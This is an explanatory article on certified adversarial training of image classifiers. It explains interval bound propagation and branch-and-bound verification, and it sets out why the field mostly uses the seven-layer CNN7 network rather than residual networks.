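# Small convolutional networks and residual networks in certified adversarial training

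## Certified training and the two kinds of network

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a program can later prove they resist small changes in the input. The methods were developed in response to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but which a network misclassifies. Most research on certified training against per-pixel changes uses CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. After 2015, ordinary image classification moved to residual networks, which can have more than a hundred layers. It is not obvious whether certified training has good reason to keep using the small network, or whether findings on it hold for larger ones, and both answers depend on how the proofs work.

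### Robustness within a radius

A classifier takes an image x and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The classifier is robust at x within a perturbation radius ε if it predicts the correct class for every image x′ that differs from x by no more than ε.

The meaning of "differs by" depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every pixel value may change by up to ε at once. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets each colour value shift by up to eight of the 255 steps of brightness on an ordinary screen. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which an attacker may concentrate in a few pixels or spread over all of them. The same ε therefore allows very different changes under the two norms. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values, and shifting each by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean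 length of about 1.74. Interval methods, the main subject here, work with ℓ∞. Certificates from Lipschitz constants or randomized smoothing are most effective under ℓ2, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026).

Three datasets carry most of the ℓ∞ work. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, use all three at the radii that have become customary:

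| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training / evaluation images | Usual ℓ∞ radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 10 handwritten digits | 60,000 / 10,000 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 10 kinds of object | 50,000 / 10,000 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64, colour | 200 kinds of object | 100,000 / 10,000 | 1/255 |

The MNIST radii are much larger than the others (0.3 is about 76/255), but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so they stay legible when pixels change by that much.

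The two main measures of a trained network are standard accuracy and certified accuracy. Standard accuracy, also called clean or natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness within the radius. Some papers instead report verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. Adversarial accuracy is the share of images on which a particular attack fails to change a correct answer, and it lies between standard and certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between certified and adversarial accuracy, but its exact value is usually unknown.

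An attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight for which a strong attack, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no adversarial example within radius 0.1. However, exhaustive search found an image within the same radius that the network classified as a two.

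### Bounding the worst case from below and from above

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a poor score. For robustness one would like to lower the worst-case loss, that is, the highest loss that any permitted x′ produces. Computing it exactly is as hard as exact verification, which is an NP-hard problem, so researchers substitute something cheaper, and they can err in either direction:

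loss at an attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from proved bounds

Adversarial training uses the left-hand side. At each step it runs an attack, most often projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back into the permitted region after each move. The network then trains on the resulting image. Networks trained this way withstand attacks well in practice, but a low loss at the point the attack found doesn't guarantee a low loss at every other point in the region, and verifiers can prove little about these networks in reasonable time.

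Certified training computes a guaranteed lower bound on how far the correct logit stays above each of the others, and uses these bounds in the loss in place of the actual margins. When this loss is low, the proof of robustness is nearly complete. Standard accuracy falls because the network must satisfy bounds that may be far more pessimistic than the actual margins.

"Certified adversarial training" usually refers to methods that combine an attack, which searches for a bad point, with bounds, which keep the network's robustness provable. Nearly every leading ℓ∞ method since about 2022 combines the two, and the bounds almost always come from the same simple procedure.

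### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. It starts with an interval of radius ε around each pixel's value.

Take a neuron that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. If x₁ can move by δ₁ in either direction, the sum can move by at most |w₁|δ₁ on its account, whatever the sign of w₁, and likewise for x₂. For a whole linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, an input box with centre x and radius δ therefore becomes a box with

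- centre Wx + b
- radius |W|δ

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. A convolution is a linear layer too, so the rule covers it.

A ReLU, the function max(0, x), follows most linear layers. It never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the output interval: [−3, −1] becomes [0, 0], [1, 3] stays the same, and [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3]. In the last case the neuron is unstable, since it may be on or off depending on the input, and unstable neurons make verification hard. At the output, one computes an upper bound on each wrong logit minus the correct one. If all these bounds are below zero, no permitted change to the input can alter the answer.

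The procedure is sound, meaning that the true values always lie inside the intervals. It can also be very loose, and a network with two inputs is enough to see why. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = h₁ + h₂.

The x₂ terms cancel, so y = 2x₁ and its exact range is [−2, 2]. IBP works layer by layer. It first bounds h₁ and h₂ by [−2, 2] each, which is exact, and then adds the two intervals to get [−4, 4]. For y to reach 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 2 at the same time, which requires x₁ = 2, outside the permitted range. IBP misses the cancellation because two separate intervals don't record which values of h₁ and h₂ can occur together.

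Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general result for networks made only of linear layers. The smallest correct box has radius |W₂W₁|ε, found by multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values. IBP takes absolute values first and computes |W₂||W₁|ε, so entries of opposite sign cannot cancel. The paper calls the ratio of the first radius to the second the tightness, τ. In the example τ is 2/4, or one half; when τ = 1, IBP gives the smallest correct box.

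Gowal and colleagues avoid some of the loss by folding the last linear layer into the comparison between classes, so that they bound the difference of two logits directly instead of bounding each logit and subtracting. This removes the error added at that step, but not the error from earlier layers.

On an arbitrary network, IBP bounds are often too loose to prove anything. The method works because training on the bounds changes the network so that they become tight. Gowal and colleagues checked this by comparing the verified error from IBP alone with that from a much more exact solver, which had ten minutes per image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP gave 68.44% and the solver gave 67.96%. The bounds were looser at 2/255, where the errors were 55.88% and 49.98%.

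IBP also takes little compute, about as much as two ordinary passes through the network. For a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per pass over the training data for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP, 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for an earlier certified method with tighter bounds. They had to introduce the task gradually, raising ε slowly from 0 to the target and lowering the weight on the ordinary loss from 1, typically to one half.

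Surprisingly, tighter bounds mostly don't train better networks. De Palma attributes this to the loose bounds being smoother and more continuous, which makes them easier to optimize. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of every recent state-of-the-art method.

### The methods built on it

CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the layers inside the network and CROWN, a tighter method, for the final output. CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of in a box. CROWN-IBP usually shifts gradually to pure IBP bounds as the radius grows.

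SABR first attacks an image, then places a small box around the attacked image, inside the permitted region, and propagates only that box with IBP. Because the box leaves out most of the region, the resulting loss is not a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. However, the intervals stay narrow and the network keeps more of its standard accuracy.

MTL-IBP is simpler still. Its loss is α times the IBP loss plus (1 − α) times the loss at an attacked image, which gives adversarial training at α = 0 and IBP training at α = 1. The best α varies widely with the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.004 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. They argue that being able to adjust the loss between these two extremes matters much more than the exact formula, and they show that several such losses, including SABR, reach similar results after careful tuning.

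The newest broad comparison, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), mostly agrees. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with the same automated search, using 300 trials per method on each benchmark, and compared the full range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR generally gave the best standard accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy, though MTL-IBP's lead was small. At 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP, gave some of the best trade-offs, and the differences were modest. The choice of method therefore mattered less at the larger radius than a reader of the original papers would expect.

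Kaulen and colleagues also criticize the common practice of tuning settings on the same test images used to report results, which affects most published figures. When they tuned on separate images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were worse in every case. This alone is reason to be somewhat suspicious of small differences between papers.

### Fast bounds and complete verifiers

Training needs bounds that take a fraction of a second to compute, but verification after training can use slower, more precise methods. Fast methods such as IBP and CROWN are incomplete verifiers. When they fail to prove robustness, the network may still be robust, because the bound may just be too loose. A complete verifier can always determine whether the network is robust, given enough time, and usually does so by branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron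 on and one with it off. Each case is closer to linear and easier to bound, and the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. In the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so researchers set a time limit per image (1,800 seconds for De Palma and colleagues, 1,000 for Kaulen and colleagues) and count unfinished images as not certified.

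A network's certified accuracy can depend heavily on the verifier. De Palma and colleagues report that their MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a standard accuracy of 80.11% and a certified accuracy of 63.24% under branch and bound. Its certified accuracy falls to 51.35% with the better of CROWN and IBP bounds, and to zero with IBP alone. At 8/255, where the IBP term had far more weight in training, the verifier makes little difference. The network there has a standard accuracy of 53.35%, and its certified accuracy is 35.44% under branch and bound and 34.61% under IBP. A comparison between two networks, whether they differ in method or architecture, therefore needs the same verifier and time limit for both.

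### CNN7

CNN7 is a plain network: each layer feeds only the next one. It has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and then two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Gowal and colleagues used almost the same layout in 2018 as the largest of their three main models. The version now in use dates from 2021 and adds batch normalization after every layer but the last. This operation rescales the values in a layer by their mean and spread over a batch of images. On CIFAR-10 the layers are as follows, with output sizes and neuron counts worked out from the published layout:

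| Layer | Type | Stride | Output | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 filters, 3×3 | 1 | 32×32×64 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 64 filters, 3×3 | 1 | 32×32×64 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 128 filters, 3×3 | 2 | 16×16×128 | 32,768 |
| 4 | 128 filters, 3×3 | 1 | 16×16×128 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 128 filters, 3×3 | 1 | 16×16×128 | 32,768 |
| 6 | fully connected | – | 512 | 512 |
| 7 | fully connected | – | 10 | 10 |

Stride is the distance the filter moves at each step, so a stride of 2 halves the height and width. For TinyImageNet, the fifth layer also has stride 2, which reduces the larger images to the same 16×16 grid before the fully connected part. A ReLU follows every layer except the last.

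CNN7 is small in depth and number of neurons, but not especially small in number of weights. It has only seven layers and about 230,000 hidden neurons, but some 17 million weights, nearly all of them (32,768 × 512, or 16.8 million) in layer 6. Gowal and colleagues also trained a residual network on 64×64 images that had fewer weights (8 million) but more hidden neurons (1.8 million). Depth and neuron count matter because interval bounds must pass through the layers and a verifier must split the neurons. Researchers settled on CNN7 because of published results as well as the computation it needs.

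### Residual networks

A residual network consists of blocks, and each block computes

output = x + F(x),

where F is typically two or three convolutions with batch normalization and ReLUs between them. The path that carries x around F unchanged is the skip connection. Where F changes the size of its input, a small linear layer on the skip path makes the two shapes match.

Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced the design in 2015 because plain networks got worse beyond a certain depth. Overfitting could not be the cause, because they got worse even on the training images. On CIFAR-10, a plain network of 56 layers had a higher training error than one of 20. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and passing their output unchanged through the rest, but training didn't find that solution. In a residual block it is easy to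 find, because setting the weights of F to zero leaves output = x.

Another part of the explanation is gradients, which determine how training changes each layer. In a plain network, the gradient reaching an early layer is a product of one factor per later layer. If each factor shrinks it to 0.8 of its size, about one part in 70,000 is left after 50 layers. In a residual network, each factor is the identity plus the contribution of F, so there is always a path that carries part of the gradient back unchanged. Batch normalization already prevents much of the shrinkage in plain networks, and how much of the benefit comes from each effect is less settled than textbooks tend to suggest.

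Certified training often uses two variants of the residual network, Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt. Wide-ResNet has fewer blocks than a standard ResNet, with more filters in each. The numbers in its name are the depth and widening factor, so the 64×64 network of Gowal and colleagues, a WideResNet-10-10, has ten layers and ten times the basic number of filters. ResNeXt divides the computation in each block among several parallel groups of filters, and the number of groups is called the block's cardinality. The versions used in certified training are often shallow by ordinary standards, with as few as three blocks.

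IBP needs only one more rule to handle any of them. At the end of a block, it adds the lower bounds of x and F(x) to get the lower bound of the output, and does the same with the upper bounds. The same operation turned [−2, 2] into [−4, 4] in the example above, and here too the two intervals depend on the same inputs.

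## Which networks published studies use, and why

IBP needs only one extra addition to handle a skip connection, so early researchers could use it to train residual networks, and some did. Gowal and colleagues trained plain networks on the smaller datasets and a residual network on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64×64 pixels. Of these networks, most later ℓ∞ studies used only the largest plain one. Authors usually say little about this choice, so part of the explanation has to come from running times and verification results.

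### The networks from 2018 to 2026

Gowal and colleagues took two of their three plain networks from an earlier certified method by Wong and colleagues, so that they could compare the two methods on the same networks. On CIFAR-10, the small one has two convolutional layers, 8,300 hidden neurons and 471,000 weights. The medium one has four convolutional layers, 47,000 hidden neurons and 1.2 million weights. The third network, the ancestor of CNN7, now counts as small but was then the large one, with 230,000 hidden neurons. Its size was an argument for IBP, which required little enough computation to make such models practical.

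Gowal and colleagues' residual network, WideResNet-10-10, had a verified error of 93.87% on the reduced ImageNet at radius 1/255. This was a weak result, though better than the 99.9% error of random guessing, and they presented the network as the largest that anyone had verified with a meaningful bound. Five years later, De Palma and colleagues used CNN7, a plain network, on the same dataset and reduced the verified error to 86.70% with Exp-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP. Newer training methods probably account for much of that gain, so it is poor evidence about which architecture is better.

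Residual networks had one more period of regular use, in 2020 and 2021. The software library auto_LiRPA, released in 2020, computes bounds for any network written as a graph of standard operations. The study that introduced it trained versions of CNN7, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt, and the 2021 study that added batch normalization to CNN7 used the same three. In the 2021 study, both residual networks for CIFAR-10 have just three blocks, and all three networks have a hidden fully connected layer of 512 neurons before the output. The study also removed an average-pooling layer from the Wide-ResNet because the layer made results worse under every training method tested. In its results, CNN7, which has no such layer, performed best of the three.

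After that, the mainstream ℓ∞ papers mostly stop using residual networks. De Palma and colleagues list CROWN-IBP, SABR and STAPS (which extends SABR with attacks on the network's inner layers) among the methods whose papers used the seven-layer network or a similar one. Kaulen and colleagues varied the architecture in 2026, but only among plain networks (CNN5, a narrow and a wide CNN7, and CNN9). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems for verifiers that uses only standard and wide CNN7 networks.

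Research on bounds that take more computation uses even smaller networks. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses certified-trained networks with 166,406 weights for MNIST and 416,506 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network is about one fortieth the size of CNN7.

| Work | Year | Networks | Reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 2018 | Three plain networks; WideResNet-10-10 on reduced ImageNet | IBP is cheap enough to train larger models |
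| Work that added batch normalization | 2021 | CNN7, Wide-ResNet, ResNeXt | CNN7 gives the best results of the three |
| De Palma and colleagues | 2023 | CNN7 on every dataset | Same network as previous work |
| *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* | 2026 | CNN7 | Performs consistently well across settings |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 2026 | CNN5, narrow and wide CNN7, CNN9 | Tests an earlier finding that the wide CNN7 has the best depth and width |
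| Ladner and colleagues | 2026 | CNN7 and wide CNN7 | Strong certified classifiers that are hard to verify |

The stated reasons for using CNN7 are mostly its good results and its use in earlier papers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also mentions the amount of computation required, but only as the reason for doubling the stride of the last convolution on TinyImageNet.

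Researchers may have chosen CNN7 because it trains faster or because verifiers can handle it, but this is an inference. Shared code may also be a reason, though nobody in the table gives it. Someone who starts from working code with a tuned network is likely to keep that network unless they have a reason to change it. De Palma and colleagues built their methods on the training code from 2021, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* takes its data preparation from CTBench, a common library for certified training.

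### Comparability

De Palma and colleagues write that their seven-layer architecture, CNN7, "enjoys widespread usage (with minor modifications) in the verified training literature". This is a sensible reason to use it, because if a paper introduces both a new loss function and a new network, readers can't tell which one improved the result. But the same reason would apply to any standard network, so it explains why people continue to use CNN7, not why it became the standard.

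The name "CNN7" also covers a few related networks, which makes results harder to compare. The main results table of De Palma and colleagues reports the best published figure for each earlier method on any architecture. Several of those figures, including the ones for SABR and plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, come from a network twice as wide as the one they trained. They also compute batch normalization statistics from attacked images during training, which earlier users of the same architecture did not do. The strides used on TinyImageNet differ as well.

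Good results are a better reason to choose CNN7, but they also have limits. In the same table, SortNet, a network designed to be robust by construction, has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.39% against 35.44% for the best CNN7. At 2/255, CNN7 does better, with 63.78% against 56.94% for SortNet. CNN7 is therefore a strong choice among ordinary ReLU networks, but not the best network at every radius.

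### Training time

The figures below are training times for the three networks in the 2021 work, in seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data). They were measured for IBP at the full radius on a single consumer graphics card of the time.

| Dataset | CNN7 | Wide-ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.9 | 81.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.8 | 114.7 | 102.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 431.4 | 399.8 | 430.5 |

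The residual networks take about twice as long to train as CNN7 on CIFAR-10 and nearly three times as long on MNIST. Interval bounds account for part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, an epoch of ordinary training takes 30.0 seconds for CNN7 and 43.7 for the Wide-ResNet, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio rises to about 2.1 when training uses interval bounds.

CNN7 loses its speed advantage on TinyImageNet, where the Wide-ResNet is 7% faster and the ResNeXt takes practically the same time. The residual networks differ between datasets, which complicates the comparison. On TinyImageNet, the Wide-ResNet has more filters, and the ResNeXt has six much narrower blocks instead of three. CNN7 also scales badly with image size, because its first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position in the image. If the fifth convolution kept a stride of 1 on 64×64 images, it would output 131,072 values,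 and the next layer would need 67 million weights instead of 16.8 million. This is probably why later papers use a stride of 2.

Training time also depends on the training method. With CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet, an epoch while the radius is still growing takes 663.8 seconds for CNN7, 592.1 for the Wide-ResNet and 883.1 for the ResNeXt. A residual network can therefore take more or less time to train than CNN7, depending on its architecture.

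The factor of two in training time matters more when a study trains many networks. An IBP run of 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 took about 2.4 hours for CNN7 and 5.1 for the Wide-ResNet, and a research group can easily do either. A search over 300 settings, the number Kaulen and colleagues used per method and benchmark, would take about 30 days with CNN7 and 64 with the Wide-ResNet. Training time is thus a fair reason to prefer CNN7 for heavily tuned experiments on CIFAR-10. The same papers also use CNN7 on TinyImageNet, where training time is not a reason to prefer it.

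### How branch and bound works, and what it costs

Verification after training can take far longer than training itself. De Palma and colleagues verify each image as follows:

1. Run IBP and CROWN. If either proves that the correct logit always stays ahead of the others, the image is certified and the remaining steps are unnecessary.
2. Otherwise, compute an interval for the input of every ReLU. IBP gives a first version, and α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of CROWN's straight lines to improve the bound, then narrows the intervals of the unstable neurons.
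3. Use these intervals to compute a lower bound on the margin between the correct logit and each wrong one. If all the bounds are positive, the proof is complete.
4. If not, pick an unstable neuron and create one case with it on and one with it off.
5. Compute new bounds for both cases. Close each case whose bounds are positive, and split the others again at another unstable neuron.

Attacks run alongside these steps, and the search ends early if one of them finds an adversarial example.

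Splitting helps because it removes the error that an unstable neuron introduces. Suppose the input of a ReLU lies in [−1, 3]. CROWN's upper line for this neuron rises from 0 at input −1 to 3 at input 3. At input 0 the line is at 0.75, although the true output is 0. After a split, the neuron's output equals its input in the positive case and is zero in the negative case, so neither case needs an approximation. De Palma and colleagues choose which neuron to split partly by the area of the triangle between the ReLU and this line. This area is half the product of the endpoints' distances from zero, or 1.5 here, so neurons whose intervals reach far to both sides of zero tend to be split first.

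Each split replaces one case with two, so if no case closes, there are 1,024 cases after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty. If only 1% of CNN7's 230,000 hidden neurons were unstable for some image, the full tree would have 2 to the power of 2,300 cases, too many for any computer to check. Branch and bound succeeds only when the bounds are good enough to close most cases after a few splits. Certified training produces such bounds by narrowing the intervals and leaving fewer neurons unstable.

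Doubling a verifier's time limit allows only about one more round of branching, because each round doubles the number of cases. A verifier that processes 1,000 cases per second would get through 1.8 million in 1,800 seconds, but 21 rounds would produce more than that. It couldn't finish an image that needs 30 rounds on most branches within any practical time limit, even if the network is robust on that image.

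Images that the verifier does not finish count as not certified, so the gap between certified accuracy and true robust accuracy grows with the number of unfinished images. Ladner and colleagues give these numbers for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, with 1,000 seconds per image and 10,000 images per network. The last column, calculated by addition, shows what the certified accuracy would be if every unfinished image were robust.

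| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
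| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's. However, the share of images the verifier did not finish is nearly eight points higher for the wide network, so these results cannot settle which network is more robust. A researcher who has to report certified accuracy will still pick the standard network, so verification time can favour small networks without anyone stating it as a reason. At 1,000 seconds each, the wide network's 1,433 unfinished images took more than 16 days of computing and produced no certificates.

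Width may not be the only cause, because the wide network also has higher standard accuracy, which often goes with a lower weight on the IBP loss and therefore looser bounds. At 8/255, where IBP usually has much more weight in training, the share of unfinished images is almost the same for both networks. The extra computation for a larger network seems to be a problem mainly at small radii.

Verification also limited which networks De Palma and colleagues could report on, even though they used the small CNN7. On the reduced ImageNet, they attempted branch and bound only for networks trained with a weight of at least 0.05 on the bounds, because verifying the others would have taken too much computation. They suspect that lower weights would have given better trade-offs.

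### Residual networks and current verifiers

None of this is specific to residual networks. A skip connection has no ReLU of its own, so it adds nothing to split. But a deep or wide residual network may have many more ReLUs in its blocks, as the WideResNet-10-10 does, and each case takes longer to bound when there are more layers.

The best public test is VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers that started in 2020. The organizers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The 2026 competition included two sets of residual networks and the set of CNN7 networks whose accuracies appear above.

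| Problem set | Networks | Weights | Problems | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Two residual networks, eight blocks each | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80.0% | 79.0% | 68.5% |
| TinyImageNet | One residual network, eight blocks | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 88.5% | 89.0% | 68.0% |
| Challenging Certified Training | Six CNN7 networks, three of them wide | – | 60 | 360 s on average | 63.3% | 55.0% | 33.3% |

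CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into 100 classes. The larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks has 19 convolutional and two linear layers and is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard residual network in ordinary image classification. α,β-CROWN won the competition overall, and Vibecheck came second.

The solved shares in the table reflect how people selected the images as much as how hard the networks are, so they don't show that residual networks are easier to verify than CNN7. The organizers of the two residual sets removed every image that CROWN could certify on its own, but otherwise chose images at random. The CNN7 set is deliberately weighted towards slow problems. For each network, it has two problems that took α,β-CROWN under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that it had failed to finish in 1,000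 seconds.

Counterexamples also slightly raise the shares of problems solved. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 16% to 19% of each of the three sets by finding adversarial examples, though it proved nothing. α,β-CROWN certified 127 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and left 40 undecided. On TinyImageNet, it certified 139 and left 23 undecided.

Still, the residual results rule out the simplest version of the verification argument. On residual networks with about 20 layers, current tools can certify many images in under two minutes each, including images on which CROWN alone fails. These networks were trained with CROWN bounds, which helped. The set is also limited, because an earlier edition had four CIFAR-100 networks and the organizers kept only the two medium-sized ones to reduce the difficulty.

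The number of weights alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG16, a plain network with 138 million weights, built for full-size ImageNet photographs. Some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few neurons unstable. A network with a tenth of the weights can be much harder to verify if every pixel may change.

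### Whether tools or results kept the field on small networks

Limited tools partly explain why researchers used plain networks before 2018, but they explain less of the choice after that. Most early verifiers accepted only fully connected layers and treated a convolution as a very large fully connected layer, which wasted much of the computation. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) bounds convolutions directly and also handles pooling, batch normalization and residual blocks.

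For a residual block, CNN-Cert first bounds each ReLU with two straight lines, as CROWN does. The convolutional path F(x) then has an upper bound of the form Ax + B, where A and B are known numbers, and a lower bound of the same form. The skip connection adds x, so the upper bound for the whole block is

x + F(x) ≤ (A + I)x + B,

where I is the identity, which leaves x unchanged. The method then carries this expression back through the earlier layers to the input image.

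Linear bounds can keep a cancellation between the two paths of a residual block, x and F(x), that IBP loses. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and F(x) equals −x/2. CNN-Cert adds the coefficients, 1 and −1/2, before computing the range, and gets the exact range [−1/2, 1/2]. IBP computes a range for each path first, then adds [−1, 1] and [−1/2, 1/2] to get [−3/2, 3/2], which is three times too wide.

Boopathy and colleagues also estimated that CNN-Cert takes about as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. In their tests, it ran up to 11 times as fast as CROWN and up to 17 times as fast as Fast-Lin, another method based on linear bounds, and its bounds were similar or better. CNN-Cert computes bounds for networks that are already trained, so its results don't show that certified training works well on residual networks. But Gowal and colleagues trained a residual network with IBP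 in the same year, and from 2020 auto_LiRPA could compute bounds for residual networks both during and after training. α,β-CROWN now uses that library.

A lack of tools therefore cannot explain why residual networks largely disappeared from published studies after 2021. By then researchers had already trained all three architectures with the same code, and CNN7 had performed best. The residual networks took twice as long to train on CIFAR-10, possibly took longer to verify, and did not improve certified accuracy, so dropping them was reasonable. But the decision rested on a narrow comparison. The residual networks had only three to six blocks, and the training methods were plain IBP, CROWN-IBP and an improved form of IBP, which all predate SABR and MTL-IBP.

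## What the mathematics of interval bounds says about depth, width and skip connections

The 2021 comparison of CNN7 with two residual networks was too narrow to show whether depth or skip connections are bad for interval bounds in general. Part of the answer follows from the rules of IBP alone.

The width of an interval is a neuron's upper bound minus its lower bound, and it largely determines how high the IBP loss is when training starts. Tightness is the smallest correct width divided by the width that IBP computes, so it measures how much IBP overestimates the width. A network can have narrow intervals that are very loose, or wide intervals that are exact.

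### How interval width grows before training

In a layer where every neuron has n inputs, the linear step multiplies the width of each input interval by the absolute value of its weight and adds up the results. On average, this multiplies the interval width by n × E|W|, where E|W| is the average absolute weight.

The ReLU then halves the average width. To see why, pair the interval [−1, 3] with its mirror image, [−3, 1]. The ReLU turns them into [0, 3] and [0, 1]. The two output widths add up to 4, which is the width of a single input interval, so their average is half of it. The same is true of every mirrored pair, and random weights that are symmetric around zero make both members of a pair equally likely. A whole layer therefore multiplies the average interval width by

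(n/2) × E|W|.

Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, derive this factor and use it to explain why certified training used to need such long warm-up periods. (This is the 2021 work that added batch normalization to CNN7.) Common software libraries start training from Xavier initialization, for which the factor is √n/4. This corresponds to drawing each weight evenly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, so that the average absolute weight is 1/(2√n). For the six hidden layers of CNN7 on CIFAR-10, the factors are as follows:

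| Layer | Inputs per neuron (n) | Growth of interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 576 | 6.0 each |
| 4 and 5 | 1,152 | 8.5 each |
| 6 | 32,768 | 45.3 |

The product of the factors is about 152,000. At radius 8/255, each pixel has an interval of width 0.063, which would grow to roughly 9,600 by the last hidden layer without batch normalization. Kaiming initialization, which is meant for ReLU networks, makes the intervals grow faster, with factors of 14.7 at n = 576 and 111 at n = 32,768. In a test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CNN7 also had a slightly higher verified error with Kaiming initialization (68.07%) than with Xavier initialization (67.01%).

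The formula also shows how to stop the growth. Weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ have an average absolute value of σ√(2/π). Setting (n/2) × σ√(2/π) equal to 1 gives

σ = √(2π)/n.

Shi and colleagues call this IBP initialization. At n = 576 it gives the weights a standard deviation of 0.0044, compared with 0.024 for Xavier initialization. At n = 32,768 the weights are about 42 times smaller than Xavier weights.

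Such small weights also shrink the ordinary signal. In each layer, the variance of a neuron's value is multiplied by π/n, so at n = 576 typical values shrink to about 7% of their former size. Batch normalization restores the signal by dividing it by its standard deviation, which widens the intervals again when that deviation is below 1. The initialization therefore helps only briefly. For CNN7 with batch normalization, it reduced the logarithm of the total growth from 16.29 to 11.56 in the first epoch, but only from 11.90 to 11.24 in the fourth.

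### Adding a skip connection

In a residual block, IBP adds the interval widths of the two paths, x and F(x). If the branch F multiplies the width by g, the whole block multiplies it by 1 + g. The block therefore doubles the width even when the branch keeps it constant (g = 1). Three such blocks multiply the width by 8, eight blocks by 256, and 16 blocks, the number in ResNet-50, by 65,536.

The strength of this argument against residual networks depends on the size of the branch. Under Xavier initialization, two 3×3 convolutions over 64 channels multiply the interval width by about 36 without a skip connection and by 37 with one, so the convolutions cause nearly all of the growth. The doubling only becomes important once IBP initialization has reduced the branch to g = 1. A smaller branch avoids most of it. With g = 1/16, 16 blocks multiply the interval width by only 2.6.

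Shi and colleagues point out that their initialization extends to residual networks if one halves the weights that follow each skip connection. This has the same effect as halving the block's output, and it brings the growth back to 1.

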